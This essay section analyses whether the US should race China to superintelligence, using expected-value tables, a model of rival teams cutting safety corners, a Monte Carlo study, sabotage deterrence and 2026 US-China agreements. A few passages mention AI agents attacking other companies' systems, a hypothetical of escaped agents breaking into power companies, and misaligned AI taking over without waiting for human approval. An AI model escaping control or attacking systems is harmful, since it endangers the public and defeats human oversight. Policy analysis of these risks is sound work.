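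People at Chinese AI companies can feel they are in a race whatever their government intends. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year, but says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would end his career even if he stopped. He also says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An American slowdown might weaken that second motive, but Liu would still face Chinese competitors.

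## Does a preference for a US developer justify racing?

Someone who is sure they want the United States to build superintelligence first still has to decide how much danger to accept to make that more likely. Racing improves the US's chances of being first, but it can also raise the risk that nobody survives.

### How much risk is a better chance of winning worth?

Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first, and some policy, such as letting American companies skip safety tests, would raise it to 90 percent. With the usual values of 1 for US-first and 0.6 for China-first, the average value of a future that people survive is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 without the policy and 0.96 with it. If the risk of extinction is p before the policy and the policy adds d, the two options are equally good when

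(1 − p − d) × 0.96 = (1 − p) × 0.92

which works out to d = (1 − p) × 0.042. The policy is worthwhile only if it costs humanity less than about 4 percent of its chance of survival. This table gives the most risk it can add, in percentage points, before it does more harm than good:

| Risk before the policy | US chance rises from 80% to 90% | Same, but the value gap is only 0.1 | China speeds up too, so the US chance rises only to 82% |
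|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who thinks we are probably doomed can accept much less extra risk from racing than an optimist can. If people have only a 10 percent chance of surviving, one extra percentage point of risk removes a tenth of that chance. This contradicts the argument people sometimes make that we have little to lose by racing if we are probably doomed anyway.

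Thinking that American developers are safer makes little difference to this. If the risk is 45 percent when the United States is first and 50 percent when China is, the policy can add 2.6 percentage points instead of 2.1.

Nobody can measure the risk to within a percentage point or two, so the test can't settle close cases. But Christiano puts the risk of takeover over the next year at about 10 percent, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. If "significantly" means five percentage points, going at full speed fails the test even with the larger value gap. Some of that added risk would have come later anyway, but going at full speed also leaves less time to find a way of avoiding it.

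Policies that add no danger, such as guarding model weights against theft, pass easily.

### Why rivals cut corners

US policymakers can't choose how much risk a race adds, because that depends on how each side responds to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this interaction.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

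A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It is the same as the value gap, so an American who values US-first at 1 and China-first at 0.6 has an enmity of 0.4.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and beating a rival whose safety level is s is worth s × e. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose that safety level, or complete safety if µ/(2e) is above 1.

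If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity (how much the teams dread losing to each other). The greater the enmity, the larger the lead the winner needs to reach a given level of safety. With an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.4 allows complete safety. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4.

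Here is the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as giving up all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
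| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, which matters because several American companies are racing one another as well as China. Information can also increase the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that learns it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that learns a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. But once teams know their own strength, as AI companies roughly do, telling one another how strong they are can reduce the danger if enmity is low. With two teams and an enmity of 0.4, sharing this information reduces the chance of disaster from 52 to 35 percent.

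The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that any team can choose complete safety, which Yudkowsky and Soares think no developer can do at present. It treats all teams as equally hostile to one another and their capabilities as independent, whereas Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. Teams in the model can't sign a treaty, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help teams avoid the worst outcomes. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so it may understate the risk of a race in which one leader calls the danger a hoax.

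Still, in the model, a preference for winning can itself be dangerous. If leaders in both countries only slightly preferred to win, they would take few risks to win. Bessent's view that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead is close to an enmity of 1.

### A calculation that favours racing

A Monte Carlo analysis from 2024, *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, came out in favour of a race, which its pseudonymous writer had not expected. The Monte Carlo method draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to get an average. The writer was estimating the effects of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as superintelligence would, and used these average inputs:

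| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds it without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A joint international project builds it | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The writer guessed that China was a year behind. On average, racing scored 0.754 and not racing scored 0.722. If the United States instead gave up racing and tried to persuade China to join an international project, the score was 0.748 with a 10 percent chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20 percent chance. The writer tried only those two chances. On the same inputs, the attempt would match racing at about a 13 percent chance of success, or 18 percent if the joint project's own risk were 10 percent rather than 2.

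The result depends heavily on how often the United States wins. An average of 0.754 implies that it wins only about 53 percent of the races, which is surprisingly low for a country with a year's lead. The writer drew the two countries' arrival dates separately, so in many draws the technology was easy for China and hard for the United States. A reader suggested drawing one date for the United States and putting China a year behind it, give or take a year. The United States then wins about 84 percent of the time, and racing is worth 0.82. The international project would need a 38 percent chance of success to match that.

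The comparison also assumes that China is certain to build superintelligence first if the United States doesn't race, which unfairly favours racing. A second reader objected that China might well slow down too, and that the United States could still be first without racing. If holding back makes the United States no safer than racing would, it is still better than racing when the chance of being first anyway is above about 24 percent, using the original estimate for racing, or about 74 percent, using the corrected one.

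Even 74 percent is too high if American developers are safer when they hold back, as one would expect. The analysis includes no estimate of the risk if the United States wins without racing, so it can't be used to work out how much racing adds to the risk from American developers. With the corrected odds and everything else unchanged, racing is the worse choice if the risk from a racing America is above about 22 percent. The writer used 10 percent for that risk but admitted that their own estimate was about 55 percent.

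The value gap between the two countries is only 0.15 in this analysis, less than half the gap in the usual example. A person who sees little difference between an American and a Chinese future could therefore still favour a race if they thought Chinese developers were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The evidence on safety practices supports a difference in risk of perhaps a few percentage points. If a Chinese developer that wasn't racing had a risk of 10 percent instead of 15, not racing would be worth 0.765, which is more than the original estimate for racing but less than the corrected one.

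### When racing defeats its own purpose

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a "suicide race" because everybody loses if anybody's AI escapes control. Even if he is right, a country might do better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the Monte Carlo analysis thought the United States and China were in one, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies may be too.

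Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the two countries face a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

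An example shows how an American might see it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent if neither country races, 30 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. The United States has an 80 percent chance of being first if both countries do the same thing, 95 percent if it races alone and 20 percent if China does. The expected values for someone with the usual preference are:

| | China holds back | China races |
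|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| US races | 0.69 | 0.55 |

This is a trust dilemma for the United States, which should race if China is racing but not otherwise. If racing alone added less than about 5.5 points to the risk instead of 20, the United States would do better to race in both cases, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma.

China's incentives can be different even if the risks are the same. Suppose its leaders value China-first at 1 and US-first at 0.6. If both countries hold back, the result is worth 0.61 to them, but if China races alone it is worth 0.64. They are tempted to cheat because a secret sprint would raise their chance of winning from 20 percent to 80. They would lose that temptation if the risk of racing alone were 34 percent instead of 30, so it matters a lot how dangerous they believe the technology is. An agreement would also need a way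 to detect a sprint by the country that is behind.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments require only that each government understands that a disaster would kill its own citizens, not that it cares about the other country's.

Racing can damage democracy enough to make it pointless, even if it adds no risk of extinction. A crash programme would probably put the most capable AI in the hands of a few officials and executives working in secret, which would create good conditions for a coup. Suppose a Chinese win is worth 0.6, and racing raises the American chance of being first from 80 to 90 percent but lowers the value of an American win from 1 to 0.95. The average value of a future that people survive then falls from 0.92 to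 0.915.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that an arms race can leave a country worse off than if it had never started the race, even if it gains more power over its rival. Supporters of racing often overlook this because they compare the two countries with each other.

### Sabotage and war

A country that expects to lose the race may try to stop its rival from finishing. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing how states may behave, not recommending attacks.

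*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States have used sabotage in the past. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and the United States and Israel used a cyberattack against Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side can see what the other is building and is able to stop it. But either side could keep its project secret, or secure it well enough that the other could not sabotage it.

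If the threat of sabotage works, racing achieves little, because the leader has to stop before it wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides down but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike. Protecting American model weights could therefore increase the risk of escalation, since the same defences could make Chinese cyber sabotage harder and leave Beijing with more violent options.

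A race could also lead to war without sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into a war.

The calculation should also include the risk of a war that people survive. Suppose the policy that raises America's chance from 80 to 90 percent also adds a 5 percent chance of a war that would halve the value of the future. The average value given survival then rises from 0.92 to only 0.936, instead of 0.96. If the risk of extinction is 50 percent, the policy does more harm than good if it raises that risk by more than 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points without the danger of war.

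### If only one side holds back

People who support racing can accept most of this and still say that American restraint alone would give China the lead. *China won't win the AI race* grants that this kind of argument can justify racing if the countries can't coordinate, though it calls the argument sloppy. It adds that people who make the argument should regret having to race and do what they can to find a way out. The argument may still hold even if nobody can win decisively, because a gradual economic and military advantage is also worth having.

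The case against stopping alone is fairly strong for people who think the risk is low. Suppose the United States stops and its chance of being first falls from 80 to 20 percent. The average value given survival drops from 0.92 to 0.68, so the chance of survival would have to be about 1.35 times as high to make up for it. If the risk of extinction starts at 10 percent, even eliminating it would not be enough. Stopping would have to reduce a 50 percent risk to about 32 percent, or a 90 percent risk to about 86.5 percent.

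If the United States stopped alone, the risk probably wouldn't fall by 18 points. Chinese developers could use the extra time for safety work, but they might keep going at the same speed and reach superintelligence a few months after the Americans would have. A unilateral stop probably makes sense only for someone who thinks that extinction is very likely or that China would stop too.

But the United States could refuse to race without stopping. It could decline to speed up, or slow down by less than its lead, as Amodei proposes, and still expect to be first. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent, a policy that lowers America's chance of being first from 80 to 78 percent has to reduce that risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Supporters of racing often treat such a small sacrifice of speed as surrender.

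The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what a country would do after winning by a year or two. If it lets its rivals catch up, it has gained little from the danger it accepted. If it wants to stop them, its only options against a nuclear power that refuses to give up may be sabotage or war. An economic lead could still be useful, but it wouldn't give the United States the permanent security that racing is supposed to bring.

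### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models, and that developers might have to "pace" AI to give society time to prepare.

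Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories of a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down AI, in case the world needs them. The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, which is the same problem the trust dilemma describes.

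Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement had 1,224 signatures the day after publication and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, and xAI was notably absent. A company whose staff don't want to slow down could undermine an agreement among the others.

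Soares thought the statement was too soft. It says that society may need time for security measures and stronger oversight, but he doesn't believe either could restrain a superintelligence that was improving itself. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording because it allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign. The wording also makes it unclear from the signatures how many of these employees would support a slowdown if it meant their company, or their country, would lose its lead.

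Someone who wants the United States to win could have signed without contradicting that preference. The tools would let the US government check whether China was keeping a promise. Without them, it would have to either race or trust China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue could therefore cover ordinary chatbots and military drones, and it doesn't commit either country to limits on superintelligence in the sense used here.

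The channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped and broke into American power companies, Beijing could tell Washington that it hadn't ordered an attack. But it was unclear in September which incidents the channel would cover or how much each government would have to reveal. A government that feared embarrassment could decide that a small escape wasn't serious enough to mention.

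China's account of the talks focused more on misuse. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Neither government wants terrorists to have a dangerous model, so preventing misuse is much easier to agree on than limiting how fast each country develops its own models. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

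Bessent had higher hopes for the next meeting. On 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could make both countries' developers safer without changing who is ahead.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

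The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar pledge, limited to nuclear weapons, in November 2024. Neither government has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

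The pledge might prevent a war caused by a machine misreading a radar signal. It would do less against a takeover, because a misaligned AI wouldn't wait for human approval, and the pledge doesn't limit what either country trains. So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in major military operations. None of this requires either government to slow down, and nobody has announced any inspections. Trump and Xi can take up the question again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

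### Does wanting to win make a deal harder?

Countries can reach agreements while strongly preferring to win. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The military pledge at the Shenzhen meeting also came only three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, but it is weaker evidence because neither side gave up much by making it.

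A strong preference does make it more tempting to break an agreement. Go back to the example in which the risk is 10 percent if both countries hold back, and the United States can raise its chance of winning from 80 to 95 percent by racing in secret. The most extra risk it would accept to do this depends on how much it wants to win:

| Value of China-first (US-first = 1) | Extra risk at which cheating stops being worthwhile |
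|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 points |
| 0.6 | 5.5 points |
| 0 | 14 points |

Beijing could trust American leaders to keep the agreement if they only slightly preferred a US developer and believed that cheating was even a little dangerous. If they thought a Chinese win was as bad as extinction, Beijing would need much stricter inspections. Bessent's public remarks give Chinese officials reason to assume that American leaders do think this, even if he was exaggerating to persuade an American audience. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax gives them further reason for distrust, because a leader who sees no danger in cheating has no reason of his own to keep the agreement.

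The preference also affects what Washington will offer. Its chip controls may be the most valuable thing it could trade for Chinese limits on AI, but a government determined to stay ahead won't trade them. Beijing might not concede much for looser controls anyway, since it has turned down the H200 chips that Washington lets Nvidia sell to China.

According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with the military agreement. Keeping the lead may be unrelated to a promise to keep a human involved in launching an attack, but it couldn't be unrelated to an agreement to slow down, because each government would be asking the other to give up some of its chance of winning.
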